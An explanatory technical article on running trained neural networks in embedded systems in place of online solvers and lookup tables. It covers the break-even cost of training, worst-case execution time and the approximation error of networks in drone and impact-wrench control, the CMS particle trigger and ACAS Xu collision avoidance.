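# Neural networks in embedded systems: moving computation to design time, and what it does to robustness

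## What does it mean to move computation from run time to design time?

An embedded system is a computer built into a device to do a set task, such as holding a drone level or timing an engine's fuel injection. It has to deliver each answer before a deadline, often hundreds of times a second, using only the memory on its chip and the energy from its battery. Its designers fix these limits before it is sold. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which designers set using examples. After that, the device only has to evaluate the function. Most of the work therefore moves from run time, when the deployed device is operating, to design time, before it ships. This can save a great deal of time and storage. It also affects robustness, which is how well the device keeps working when its inputs, surroundings or hardware differ from what its designers assumed.

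### The device and the network

Embedded systems usually run on a microcontroller, a single chip with a processor, a small working memory (RAM) and a larger permanent memory (flash) for the program and its constants. *TinyMPC* (Alavilli, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) lists the hardware of eight robots. The most limited is the microrobot Robobee, with 128 bytes of RAM and 2 kB of flash. The Crazyflie, a 27-gram quadrotor, has a little under 200 kB of RAM, 1 MB of flash and a processor that draws 0.15 watts. A four-legged Unitree robot carries three computers with 4 GB of RAM each. According to *NMPCM* (2025), a work on control software for microcontrollers, most miniature robots leave complex tasks to an off-board computer because their RAM, flash and processor speed are limited. Few microcontrollers have circuits for floating-point arithmetic, the standard way of computing with fractions,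 so the rest have to do it with slower sequences of ordinary instructions.

A feed-forward network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b thus turns its input x into

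h = max(0, Wx + b),

and the final layer leaves out the max. Without the ReLU, any stack of layers would collapse into one weighted sum. With it, the network is piecewise affine: the input space divides into flat-sided regions, and inside each region the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

Such a function can be small. In *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning*, Karg and Lucia (2018) built a neural network controller for two masses joined by springs. It has four inputs (two positions and two speeds), six hidden layers of six units each, and one output (a force). The first hidden layer has 4 × 6 weights and 6 biases, the other five have 42 parameters each, and the output layer has 7, for a total of 247. At eight bytes each, these take up 1.93 kB. One evaluation takes 210 multiplications, about as many additions and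 36 comparisons with zero, whatever the input.

Training finds the 247 numbers. Designers gather pairs of inputs and desired outputs, measure the network's average error on them, and run an optimization program that adjusts every weight many thousands of times to reduce that error. Inference means evaluating the trained network on a new input. *Embedded Neural Networks for Robot Autonomy* (Aguasvivas Manzano, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual workflow, in which designers record data from the hardware, train the network on a PC, convert it into C code with the weights as constants, and load that code onto the microcontroller. The paper also gives a limit on network size. If the designer allots a fraction γ of S bits of memory to the parameters, the network can have at most γS/32 parameters of 32 bits each. Using all of an 8,192-bit memory would allow 256. The paper's 69-parameter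 network fitted on an Arduino Uno, a common hobby board, but a larger network with a convolutional layer and three fully connected layers did not.

### Three ways to get an answer

A device that must turn a measured state into a motor command can compute the command afresh each time. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller solves an optimization problem at every step. It finds the sequence of commands that minimizes an objective over a short future horizon while respecting the machine's limits, applies the first command, then measures again and repeats the process. Alavilli and colleagues ran such a solver on the Crazyflie 500 times a second with a horizon of 15 steps. In their largest problem, avoiding a moving obstacle at 100 solves a second, each solve involved 316 unknowns and 420 constraints. The solver repeats a cycle of updates until the remaining error falls below a tolerance,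 so the amount of computation varies with the problem. Even here, the team did some of the computation at design time. They calculated the computationally demanding matrices in advance and stored them, so the chip never has to invert a matrix. OSQP, the established solver they used as a benchmark, did not fit in the Crazyflie's memory.

A second possibility is to solve the problem beforehand for a grid of states and store the answers, as designers have done for aircraft collision avoidance. The device then finds the nearest grid points and interpolates between them. A table with k values for each of d variables has k^d entries, so its size grows exponentially with the number of variables. The sizes below assume 20 values per variable and four bytes per entry.

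| Variables | Entries | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 1.6 kB |
| 3 | 8,000 | 32 kB |
| 4 | 160,000 | 640 kB |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 12.8 MB |
| 6 | 64 million | 256 MB |
| 7 | 1.28 billion | 5.12 GB |

The Crazyflie's flash could hold the table for four variables but not for five, and the quadrotor's state in the TinyMPC experiments has twelve. A coarser grid makes the table smaller but the answers between grid points worse, and ten values for each of seven variables still make ten million entries. Interpolation also takes more computation as variables are added, since a cell of a seven-dimensional grid has 128 corners.

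Explicit MPC is a cleverer kind of table. For a linear system with linear limits and a quadratic cost, the exact MPC law is piecewise affine, so engineers only need to store the boundaries of the regions and one formula for each. According to *A Neural Network Architecture to Learn Explicit MPC Controllers from Data* (2019), engineers use it when the hardware cannot solve the problem online, either because there is too little time or because safety regulations prevent it. However, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the horizon and the number of constraints. In *Embedded Model Predictive Controller on Low-Cost Low-End Microcontroller for Electrical Drives* (2021), a horizon of two steps produced 13 regions and took 15.94 kB of program memory. Three steps produced 59 regions and took 30.01 of the available 32.77 kB, and longer horizons did not fit. *Deep Learning Alternative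 to Explicit Model Predictive Control for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2020) notes that the stored law can reach several megabytes even for small-scale systems.

The remaining option is to train a network on solved examples and evaluate the network at run time. The designer chooses the network's size. An extra input variable adds one column of weights to the first layer, whereas it would multiply the size of the grid by twenty. For the two masses, Karg and Lucia's exact law had 2,317 regions and needed 691.9 kB, while the network needed 1.93 kB. For a pendulum balanced on a cart, the exact law needed 444.7 kB and the network 4.77 kB. In simulation, the networks took on average 1.5% and 3.8% longer, respectively, than the exact laws to bring the system to rest. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) cites an earlier comparison in which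 a 17 kB network replaced a 518 kB stored law.

A network's size does not by itself determine its accuracy. A network with one wide hidden layer and slightly more memory (2.02 kB) settled the two masses 12.5% more slowly than the exact law, while the deep network was 1.5% slower. Karg and Lucia prove that deep ReLU networks of a definite size can represent an explicit MPC law exactly, but ordinary training may not find the weights that do so. The depth sufficient for exact representation also grows with the number of regions, so the tiny networks that make the approach attractive are approximations. The approximation error is the difference between the network's output and that of the table, solver or program it replaces.

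### Amortized optimization

The general form of this trade has a name, amortized optimization, and Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives it a common definition across several fields. Let c be the context, meaning everything that distinguishes one instance of the problem from the next; for a controller it is mainly the measured state. Let J(z; c) be the cost of answer z in context c. The exact answer is

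z∗(c) = the z that minimizes J(z; c).

A solver computes z∗(c) anew for each c that arrives. Amortization means paying once, in training, for a calculation that would otherwise recur with every input. The designers pick a probability distribution p over contexts and a network f(c; θ) with weights θ, and look for weights that do well on average over p. Amos distinguishes two main measures of doing well. One is regression, which minimizes the average squared distance to the exact answer:

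average over c from p of ‖f(c; θ) − z∗(c)‖².

The other uses the cost directly and minimizes

average over c from p of J(f(c; θ); c).

Regression needs solved examples, which can take a lot of computation to produce. Karg and Lucia generated 25,952 of them for the masses and 88,341 for the pendulum. Regression also treats all errors of the same size alike, although an error in one direction may barely change the cost and one in another direction may ruin the answer. It works poorly when a problem has more than one solution. If passing an obstacle on the left (−1) and on the right (+1) are equally good and appear equally often in the examples, the squared error is smallest at 0, which is straight ahead. The cost-based measure avoids this and needs no solved examples, but the designers must be able to compute how J changes with z, and training can get stuck at an answer that is only locally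 best.

Amos's definition covers only problems without constraints. This is a gap for control, where limits on force, voltage or position are often the reason for using MPC. Karg and Lucia handle the simplest case, limits on the command, by clipping the network's output to the permitted range. Limits on the system's state need more than clipping, because whether a command is safe depends on the states it leads to.

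### The break-even number of uses

Whether the trade pays is a matter of simple arithmetic. Let T be the one-time cost of producing the network, including the solved examples, the training runs and the testing. Let s be the cost of solving the problem once on the device and e the cost of evaluating the network once. After n uses the solver has cost ns and the network T + ne. The two are equal when

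n∗ = T / (s − e),

so the break-even number is the training cost divided by the saving per use. It exists only if s is greater than e.

Suppose a drone controller's network takes 10 hours to train and 0.5 ms to evaluate, and replaces a solver that takes 1.5 ms (these figures are invented but plausible). The network saves 1 ms per use, so it must be used 36 million times to make up for the 36,000 seconds of training. At 500 commands a second, one drone reaches that total in 20 hours of flight, and a fleet of a thousand reaches it in 72 seconds. Embedded systems suit amortization unusually well because they repeat one narrow calculation continually, in many copies. Other applications often never make up the training time, and Amos warns that learning the model frequently takes more computation than solving the original problems would have.

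An hour on a workstation is not equivalent to an hour on a microcontroller, and for a battery-powered device joules may be a better unit than time. T also recurs, because the designers have to train again if the manufacturer changes the motor or the cost function, so n∗ counts uses between such changes. Better solvers can reduce s. Mahajan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Code Generation and Conic Constraints for Model-Predictive Control on Microcontrollers with Conic-TinyMPC*, report a solver 10.6 to 142.7 times as fast as earlier embedded ones. A tenfold gain in the drone example would bring the solve down to 0.15 ms, below the network's 0.5 ms, and no number of uses would then make up for the training time. If no solver fits the memory or meets the deadline, the break-even number hardly matters, because the device cannot use a solver at all.

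### Networks with and without an exact answer to imitate

All of this assumes that z∗(c) exists and that someone can compute it, even if only slowly. When a network imitates a solver or a table, its designers can use the original computation as a reference. They can run it for any context, measure the network's approximation error, and produce more training examples wherever the error looks large. Amos adds that where J is known, it is also possible to check the quality of an answer after the fact and pass bad ones to a slower solver.

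Perception networks have no such reference. Aguasvivas Manzano and colleagues built a tyre with sensors and a network that classifies the terrain under it. No exact algorithm maps the sensor signals to "gravel", and the designers have only recordings they made on known terrain, so they cannot compute the correct output for a signal they never recorded. They did check that the microcontroller's output matched the desktop version's. This shows that the network was copied correctly, but not that either version classifies the terrain correctly. The break-even formula doesn't apply either, because there is no s to put in it.

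### What the average leaves out

Both training objectives above are averages over p, which the designers choose. In practice, the designers replace p with a finite list of examples. Contexts outside that list affect the weights only indirectly, by resembling contexts on it.

After training, the weights are frozen and only the input c can change the output. In the obstacle experiment with TinyMPC, the quadrotor received the position of a moving stick by radio, and the solver treated it as a new constraint. A network can take such an obstacle into account only if its designers foresaw obstacles, included their position in c and trained the network on enough of them. A solver can also fail if its model of the machine is wrong, but its designers do not need to anticipate each situation.

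A small average error also does little to limit the worst case. If the average error is m, the share of inputs with an error above t is at most m/t (Markov's inequality), which limits how often large errors occur but not how large they are. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 points of a rapidly oscillating function of one variable. The average error was 0.0028 and the largest was 0.19, almost seventy times as much. Errors above 0.1 can therefore affect at most 2.8% of inputs, provided that the inputs in use follow the distribution over which the average was measured. Even rare errors can occur often in an embedded system, because a controller that runs 500 times a second meets a one-in-ten-thousand input every 20 seconds on average.

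Berner and colleagues prove that, in general, adding training examples is not a practical way to guarantee a small error at every input. Suppose that all one knows about the target function is that some ReLU network of a given shape represents it. To guarantee an error below ε at every input, any method then needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to (1/ε)^d, where d is the number of input variables. With seven input variables, halving the permitted error multiplies this lower bound by 128. With 15 input variables, seven layers, coefficients up to 2 and an error of 1/1024, the bound exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. A guarantee from samples alone therefore involves the same exponential growth that ruled out the table. Achieving a small average error requires a number of samples that grows only polynomially with d. The bound may not apply if the designer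 knows more about the target, for instance that a low-degree polynomial fits it well. It also covers only learning from samples, so it does not rule out examining the finished weights.

Power grids provide a practical example. Grid operators repeatedly solve the optimal power flow problem, which sets each generator's output at the lowest total cost within the limits of the lines and machines, and neural networks can learn to imitate the solution. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) reports networks with a mean error below 1% of the generators' limits, but a search of the whole range of inputs showed that the worst violations of physical limits could be substantial. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, found a similar gap on larger grids. Their networks reached at least 95.8% cost optimality on 5,000 test cases, with mostly minor violations,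 yet the proven worst-case bounds were larger than any violation in the test set. These bounds may overstate the true worst case, which lies between the largest violation found in testing and the proven bound. Adding a penalty on the worst case to the training objective lowered the bounds. For the networks that set generator output directly, it cut the proven worst violations of the generators' power limits by at least 55%.

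## How much faster is a trained network on an embedded processor?

The break-even formula uses the time of one solve and the time of one network evaluation. A solver's time varies with the problem, but a network's is easier to predict because its designers can count the operations from the layer sizes before training, and the count hardly changes from one input to the next. How much time the network saves depends on the processor and, at least as much, on what the network replaces.

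### Counting the operations

A fully connected layer with n inputs and m units needs n × m multiplications, one for each weight. For a network with four inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output, the total is

4 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 1 = 256 + 4,096 + 64 = 4,416.

A 100 MHz processor runs 100 million cycles a second. If it completes one multiplication and the addition that follows in each cycle, the network takes about 44 microseconds. The weights between the two hidden layers account for 93% of this. A fifth input would add only 64 multiplications, or 0.64 microseconds, but doubling the width of both hidden layers would raise the total number of multiplications to 17,024.

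The first estimate assumes one multiplication per cycle, which is close to the best that a simple microcontroller can do, and leaves out the time for memory access. The network uses each weight once per evaluation, so the processor has to fetch all 4,416 of them every time. Together with the 129 biases, they take up 18.2 kB at four bytes each, usually in flash, which tends to be slower than the processor. If fetching a weight takes five cycles, and loading the matching input, multiplying, adding and counting take another five (these figures are assumptions), the network takes 0.44 milliseconds, ten times the first estimate. That is almost half of the time available to a controller that runs 1,000 times a second.

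The number of weights in a convolutional layer is a poor predictor of its running time, because the layer applies the same small set of weights at many positions across an image. A filter with nine weights applied at 10,000 positions needs 90,000 multiplications.

Real programs can be much more than ten times slower than the best case. Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2021), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, trained a network to steer a kite that tows a boat. With three inputs, six hidden layers of 30 units and one output, it needs 4,620 multiplications, nearly the same as the example above. At one multiplication per cycle, their 89 MHz microcontroller, an ARM Cortex-M3, would take 52 microseconds. It took 32.1 milliseconds on average, about 600 times as long. The paper does not break this time down, but two causes are likely. The Cortex-M3 has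 no floating-point circuits, which slows down every multiplication and addition. The network's 180 hidden units also apply the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which takes far more work than a ReLU's comparison with zero. An operation count can therefore rule a network out, but engineers have to run the network on the actual chip to know that it is fast enough.

The kite's controller was fast enough, because it had to issue a command only every 150 milliseconds and the longest network evaluation took 33.0. The state estimator, which works out the kite's position and heading from noisy measurements, took up to 30.0 milliseconds more. This delay still made the kite drop too low slightly more often. Karg and colleagues simulated 1,388 one-minute flights in which each command took effect 65 milliseconds late. The kite stayed above its minimum height of 100 metres in 1,374 of them, compared with 1,387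 when the same controller's commands took effect at once. Since the network's delay is nearly constant, they suggest that designers could include it in the optimization problem when they generate the training examples.

### The impact wrench

An impact wrench tightens bolts with rapid blows. Its motor turns a spindle, which drives a hammer against a spring until the hammer shoots forward and strikes an anvil, up to 40 times a second. If the hammer rebounds too far, it hits the end of its groove, and the vibration can harm both the tool and the person holding it. In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025) at ETH Zurich and the toolmaker Hilti set out to prevent this with MPC.

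Their controller has to choose a motor torque every millisecond. It looks 30 steps ahead for a sequence of torques that will bring the hammer squarely onto the anvil without reaching the end of the groove. The time until the next blow varies, so the solver must also find the length of each prediction step. The equations are nonlinear and include a correction that the team learned from measurements of a real wrench. The solver took 115.9 milliseconds on average and 326 at worst on a desktop computer with a 3.1 GHz Intel i9 processor, which is faster than the microcontroller in a battery-powered tool. The hammer strikes about every 27 milliseconds, so it would have struck four times before an average solve finished.

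The team therefore solved the problem in advance. They drew hammer and spindle states, hammer targets and previous torques at random from the feasible ranges, ran the solver on each combination, and recorded the torque and step length it returned. This gave them 1.5 million training examples. At the average solving time, one desktop processor would need about 48 hours to produce that many. The network has six inputs, five hidden layers of 50 tanh units and two outputs, so each evaluation takes 10,400 multiplications.

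On the same desktop, the network took 0.24 milliseconds on average, which Benazet and colleagues report as a 490-fold speed-up over IPOPT, a general-purpose solver. They do not test a solver written for small chips, and the gains of such solvers in other control problems suggest that the speed-up over one could be much smaller. The desktop timing is also weak evidence of the network's speed on the microcontroller, for which the paper gives no separate inference time. Better evidence is that the microcontroller on the test bench ran the complete control program, including the state estimator, 1,000 times a second. One evaluation on the desktop took 1.64 milliseconds, which would have missed the 1-millisecond deadline. The network does the same multiplications every time, so other software on the computer probably caused the delay.

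To test how closely the network imitated the solver, the team simulated 35,000 runs of the wrench under the network's control. At every step, they also solved the original problem and compared the two answers. A run counted as a success only if the error stayed below 2% of the output's range at every step, which is a stricter test than a small average error. The network passed in 97.99% of the runs. With this many runs, the team could be 99% confident that the true success rate was at least 97.12%, just above the 97% they had required. In the other 700 or so runs, the error exceeded 2% at least once. The success rate does not show whether the hammer hit the end of its groove in any of them. It also applies only to starting states drawn in the same way and to a simulated wrench that follows the team's model.

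In the hardware test, the wrench ran for half a second under a conventional speed controller, then for one second under the network. The angle between hammer and spindle at impact varied widely under the speed controller and much less under the network. However, it settled at about 0.16 radians instead of the intended 0.2, which the team attributes to a mismatch between their model and the real tool. The network had learned to imitate a solver that used this model, so even a perfect imitation would have had the same mismatch. Resistance was moderate and neither controller reached the limit meant to keep the hammer away from the end of the groove, so the test did not show that the network respects this limit when the speed controller fails to. The evidence for that comes from a simulation of 40 consecutive blows, in which the speed controller broke the limit repeatedly and the network did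 not.

### Replacing ordinary program code

Solvers are easy to speed up this way because they do so much work for each answer. *Neural Acceleration for General-Purpose Approximate Programs* (Esmaeilzadeh, Sampson, Ceze and Burger, 2012) tried the same substitution on ordinary programs. A programmer marks code whose result need only be approximately right, such as a step in processing an image. The compiler runs the program on sample inputs, records the marked code's inputs and outputs, and trains a small network on these pairs. It then replaces the code with a call to the network.

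Their simulated programs ran 2.3 times as fast on average, a modest gain compared with the wrench's. The ordinary code that a network replaces often needs only a few dozen or a few hundred instructions, and the rest of the program takes as long as before. The gain also depended on evaluating the network in a special circuit next to the processor. They called this circuit a neural processing unit, a term now common for the AI circuits in phones and laptops. Without such a circuit, a network with thousands of multiplications would often be slower than the code it replaced.

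Networks that replace tables do poorly in the same comparison, because reading a few stored entries and interpolating takes very little computation. In aircraft collision avoidance, a network was at first 50 times slower than the table it replaced, though it needed less storage.

### Decisions in 50 nanoseconds

CMS is a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Protons collide inside it 40 million times a second, too often for CMS to store every event. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) describes the two stages that select which events to keep. The first, the level-1 trigger, has four microseconds to decide on each event and lets about 100,000 a second through. The second runs on ordinary computers and reduces these to about 1,000 a second for storage. Nobody can recover an event once the trigger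 has rejected it (Vami, 2026, *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*).

Conventional triggers select events with features that physicists specified in advance, so they may discard signs of something nobody predicted. To reduce this risk, CMS added two networks, AXOL1TL and CICADA, that look for unusual events of any kind. According to the *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025), AXOL1TL takes 50 nanoseconds and CICADA about 100. A 100 MHz microcontroller completes five cycles in 50 nanoseconds.

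AXOL1TL is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input into a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. Its designers trained it on events recorded without any selection, nearly all of which are ordinary, so it reconstructs ordinary events well and strange ones badly. The input describes up to 19 objects, such as particle jets and muons, and the compressed form has eight numbers. In the version that Gandrakota describes, the designers left the reconstruction half off the chip to save time and used the sum of the squares of the eight numbers as an approximate anomaly score.

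A new collision occurs every 25 nanoseconds, so the trigger has to start on each event before it has finished the previous one. It runs on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits can be reconfigured. Engineers can give many of the network's multiplications their own circuits, which work at the same time, and arrange them in stages so that a new event enters while earlier ones are still passing through. Extra multiplications then mainly take up space on the chip, and the delay depends mostly on the number of stages. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics* (Gonski, Ott and colleagues, 2026) recommends FPGAs for decisions made in under a microsecond and graphics processors where flexibility matters more.

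CICADA scores a grid of 252 energy measurements. *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (Gerlach, Kauffman and Mallampalli, 2025) explains that its autoencoder has about 300,000 parameters, too many to fit on the trigger's FPGAs. The designers therefore used the autoencoder to train a second network, with about 10,000 parameters, that predicts the anomaly score directly from the measurements. This is amortization with a large network in place of the solver. Gerlach and colleagues estimate that the small network takes 16 clock cycles of 6.25 nanoseconds, or 100 nanoseconds. They also tried a network made entirely of logic gates, which took three cycles, or about 19 nanoseconds. It imitated the scores of ordinary events reasonably well but was less accurate on the rare events the trigger is meant to find.

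During 2024 the two algorithms selected more than four billion events. The events that only they selected made up less than 1% of the level-1 trigger's total output, according to Vami. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) describes the fifth version of AXOL1TL, which CMS introduced in 2025. This version adds a network component that extracts features from the input, and it uses the reconstruction error itself as the anomaly score. For most of the simulated signals tested, it caught a larger share than the fourth version did at the same total rate of selected events. Giacalone reports that the algorithm stays within the trigger's latency budget but does not give a new latency. CMS is developing a sixth version.

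The networks run alongside the conventional triggers, so an event with a low anomaly score is still kept if another trigger accepts it. An event that no trigger accepts is lost permanently, whereas the wrench's controller can correct a poor torque a millisecond later. The trigger's speed is therefore of little use if it rejects the events that physicists want.

### Bounding the worst case

To show that a device will always meet its deadline, engineers need a worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long a program can take on a given processor. An average inference time does not give this bound, and neither does timing a million runs, because the slowest case may not be among them.

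A fixed network is well suited to such a bound. Its program loops over the layers, the units in each layer and the connections into each unit, and the layer sizes determine how often each loop repeats. The input changes which instructions run only in small ways, such as through the result of a ReLU's comparison. The kite network's longest evaluation took only 3% longer than its average, while the wrench's solver took nearly three times its average at worst. Engineers can limit a solver's time by stopping it after a set number of cycles, but it may then return an unfinished answer.

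*Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (Pearce, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows how to turn this regularity into a bound on running time. It uses static timing analysis, which examines the compiled program without running it, adds up the instruction times along every possible execution path, and takes the longest total. This works only if the analysis can find every path and the processor's timing is predictable. Common neural network software fails the first condition. It may rely on an interpreter or an operating system, or contain general code that can load any network and so has many more paths than a single network needs.

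Pearce and colleagues wrote a tool that converts one trained network into plain C code. The code has loops with fixed limits, runs only that network, and needs no operating system. They compiled it for Patmos, a processor designed for timing analysis, running at 50 MHz. Their main example, a network with 24,320 connections, steers a small racing car. The car needs a new command every 100 milliseconds, in which it travels 24 centimetres at top speed. The timing analysis gave an upper bound of 82.83 milliseconds on the network's running time, so the network will always meet the deadline if the analysis tool's model of the processor is correct.

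The table compares operation counts with the reported times. The racing car's times are calculated bounds, while the other two are measured averages.

| Network | Multiplications | Processor | Time at one per cycle | Reported time | Cycles per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kite | 4,620 | Cortex-M3, 89 MHz | 52 µs | 32.1 ms | 620 |
| Impact wrench | 10,400 | Desktop i9, 3.1 GHz | 3.4 µs | 0.24 ms | 72 |
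| Racing car, fixed-point | 24,320 | Patmos, 50 MHz | 486 µs | 82.83 ms | 170 |
| Racing car, floating-point | 24,320 | Patmos, 50 MHz | 486 µs | 3,235 ms | 6,650 |

### What weakens or breaks the bound

The racing car met its deadline only with fixed-point arithmetic, which stores fractions as whole numbers with a fixed scale. With floating-point arithmetic, the upper bound on the network's running time rose 39-fold, to more than three seconds. The actual running time may be shorter, because floating-point libraries follow different paths for different numbers, for instance when they line up two numbers of very different size before adding them. The analysis has to assume that each of the thousands of operations takes the slow path unless it can rule that out, so the bound is safe but too high to be useful. Switching to fixed-point arithmetic changes the network's output slightly, so the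 designers have to test its accuracy again.

Caches cause a similar problem. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data and instructions. A weight arrives almost at once if it is already in the cache, but may take many cycles if it isn't. Whether it is there depends on what the processor did before, including work for other programs. The analysis must assume the slow case wherever it cannot prove the fast one. Patmos reduces this uncertainty by using separate caches for different purposes, including one that holds whole functions, so that the tool can more easily determine what each contains.

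Software that is faster on average can be less predictable. On a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer, Pearce and colleagues ran each of their networks a million times, both as plain C and with TensorFlow Lite, a widely used program for running networks on small devices. For the racing car network, TensorFlow Lite averaged 0.096 milliseconds and the C code 0.98, but their slowest runs took 2.269 and 1.401 milliseconds respectively. A tiny network with nine connections averaged 0.027 milliseconds in TensorFlow Lite but once took 15.1. If the deadline is strict, the C code is the better choice, even though it is ten times slower on average for the racing car. These are only the longest times observed, and neither program has a proven upper limit on its running time on this computer.

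When programs share an accelerator, the time a network takes to produce its output also depends on the other programs. Suppose a drone's only neural processing unit runs both the flight controller's network and a camera network that takes 20 milliseconds per image. If the camera network cannot be interrupted, the controller's network may have to wait up to 20 milliseconds to start. A shared connection to memory can cause smaller delays throughout the calculation. Engineers can still bound the total time by reserving fixed time slots or giving the controller priority, but they have to analyse all the programs that use the accelerator.

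In early-exit networks, the number of operations varies with the input by design. These networks have extra outputs at intermediate layers, and if one of these gives an answer with enough confidence, the network skips the remaining layers. This saves time and energy on easy inputs. Suppose an ordinary network has three blocks that take 10 milliseconds each, and its designers add a 1-millisecond exit after each of the first two. If 70% of the inputs leave at the first exit and 20% at the second, the average time falls from 30 milliseconds to 15.3. The other 10% go through all three blocks and both exits, so the worst case rises from 30 milliseconds to 32.

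The average also holds only if the inputs are as easy in use as they were in testing. If fog makes a camera's images harder to classify, many more of them may need the full 32 milliseconds, possibly in a row. A battery-powered sensor that can process its images late may still benefit from the early exits. The early-exit version is almost twice as fast on average, but a controller with a 30-millisecond deadline could use only the ordinary network.

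## How can a network that imitates a collision-avoidance table still allow collisions?

Aircraft collision avoidance is a widely studied case of networks replacing a table. The table holds a score for every possible advisory in millions of situations, so researchers can check a network against it entry by entry. The first network gave the same advisory as the table in 98% of the entries, but aircraft that follow networks of this kind can still collide. An encounter lasts a minute or more, and the system runs in a closed loop, where each advisory changes the positions from which the system calculates the next one a second later. Comparing single entries does not show where a sequence of sixty advisories leads, and it cannot reveal mistakes in the table itself.

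### A table too large for the aircraft

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that advise aircraft how to avoid each other. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers treated an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to a range of next states with known probabilities. They assigned penalties to collisions and disruptive alerts, then scored each advisory in every state using dynamic programming, which works backwards in time so that each score accounts for the best advisories that could follow.

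The horizontal part of ACAS Xu has seven inputs. Five describe the encounter from above: the distance between the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship) and the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction relative to the ownship's heading, the angle between the two headings, and the two speeds. The other two are the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory. The system can give five advisories: a weak left or right turn of 1.5 degrees a second, a strong left or right turn of 3 degrees a second, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is advised.

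Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing grid points where the scores varied smoothly made it 180 times smaller, but it still had 120 million states with five scores each, which take up 2.4 GB at four bytes a score. Certified aircraft computers could not hold this much, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues considered anything below 120 MB small enough for the older computers.

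### Reproducing scores and decisions

The aircraft follows the advisory with the highest score, so a network can reproduce every score closely and still give the wrong advisory. In an invented example, the table scores a weak right turn at −5.0 and clear of conflict at −5.2. A network that outputs −5.15 and −5.05 is off by only 0.15 on each score, but it advises clear of conflict instead of the turn. A network that outputs −4.7 and −5.5 still advises the turn, although its squared error is four times as large. In the real table, the top two scores are often close together. When Julian and colleagues trained a network on plain squared error, it reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turning advisories.

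The network learns the table's scores as well as its decisions because ACAS Xu needs both. Its sensors are imperfect, so the system considers several possible states, weights the scores for each state by its probability, and picks the advisory with the best total. When there are several intruders, it combines the scores for each of them.

The team therefore made the squared error asymmetric. Training multiplies the penalty when the network scores the table's best advisory too low or any other advisory too high. The multiplier for the best advisory is four times as large, because there are four others. An error that narrows the gap between the best advisory and the rest is now penalized more than an equal error that widens it. With this change, the network kept 90–94% of the turning advisories.

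The network had six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters, which took up 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size. Its advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of all states. In 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the rate of near collisions per 10,000 encounters was 1.27 when aircraft used the network and 1.55 when they used the table. Julian and colleagues attribute the network's lower rate to its scores changing smoothly between grid points, where the table uses the nearest entry.

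The network took 50 times as long to run as the table lookup, which was a serious drawback. One evaluation took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, but older avionics are slower. The system may also have to track 30 intruders at once, which requires hundreds of evaluations in the one second between advisories.

### Forty-five small networks

To reduce the running time, the team divided the table by previous advisory (five values) and time to loss of vertical separation (nine values), and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Only one of them has to run for each state. With the five remaining inputs, six hidden layers of 45 units and five outputs, each network has

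(5 × 45 + 45) + 5 × (45 × 45 + 45) + (45 × 5 + 5) = 270 + 10,350 + 230 = 10,850

parameters. The running time fell to 0.97 times the table's. Pruning the large network, which means removing some of its connections, would not have saved enough time.

In simulation, the first set of 45 networks had 25% more near collisions than the table. The team traced part of the problem to a sharp step in the scores. If an alert is in progress and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if they kept flying straight, the table penalizes the "clear of conflict" advisory. Far from the intruder, this penalty drops the advisory's score from about 0 to −15 or lower. A network is a continuous function, so it reproduces such a step poorly, and trying to fit the step also made the scores worse elsewhere. The team removed the penalty from the training data. Instead, the device calculated it from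 the geometry of the encounter and added it to the network's output. Moving this small calculation back to run time reduced the excess in near collisions from 25% to 6%.

The asymmetric training caused the other problem. It widened the gaps between the best and second-best scores. ACAS Xu adjusts the scores at run time, for instance to prevent a strong turn from ending too early, and with wider gaps these adjustments often failed to change the advisory when they should have. The team then trained the networks to reproduce the decisions that the table gives after the adjustments.

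The table below shows the results over 10 million simulated encounters. Julian and colleagues had by then revised the original collision-avoidance table to stop it from interrupting its alerts, so these figures cannot be compared with the earlier ones. A reversal is a switch from advising a turn in one direction to advising a turn in the other.

| Version | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
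|---|---|---|---|
| Revised table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.70% |
| First 45 networks | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.75% |
| Penalty calculated separately | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.35% |
| Trained on adjusted decisions | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.14% |

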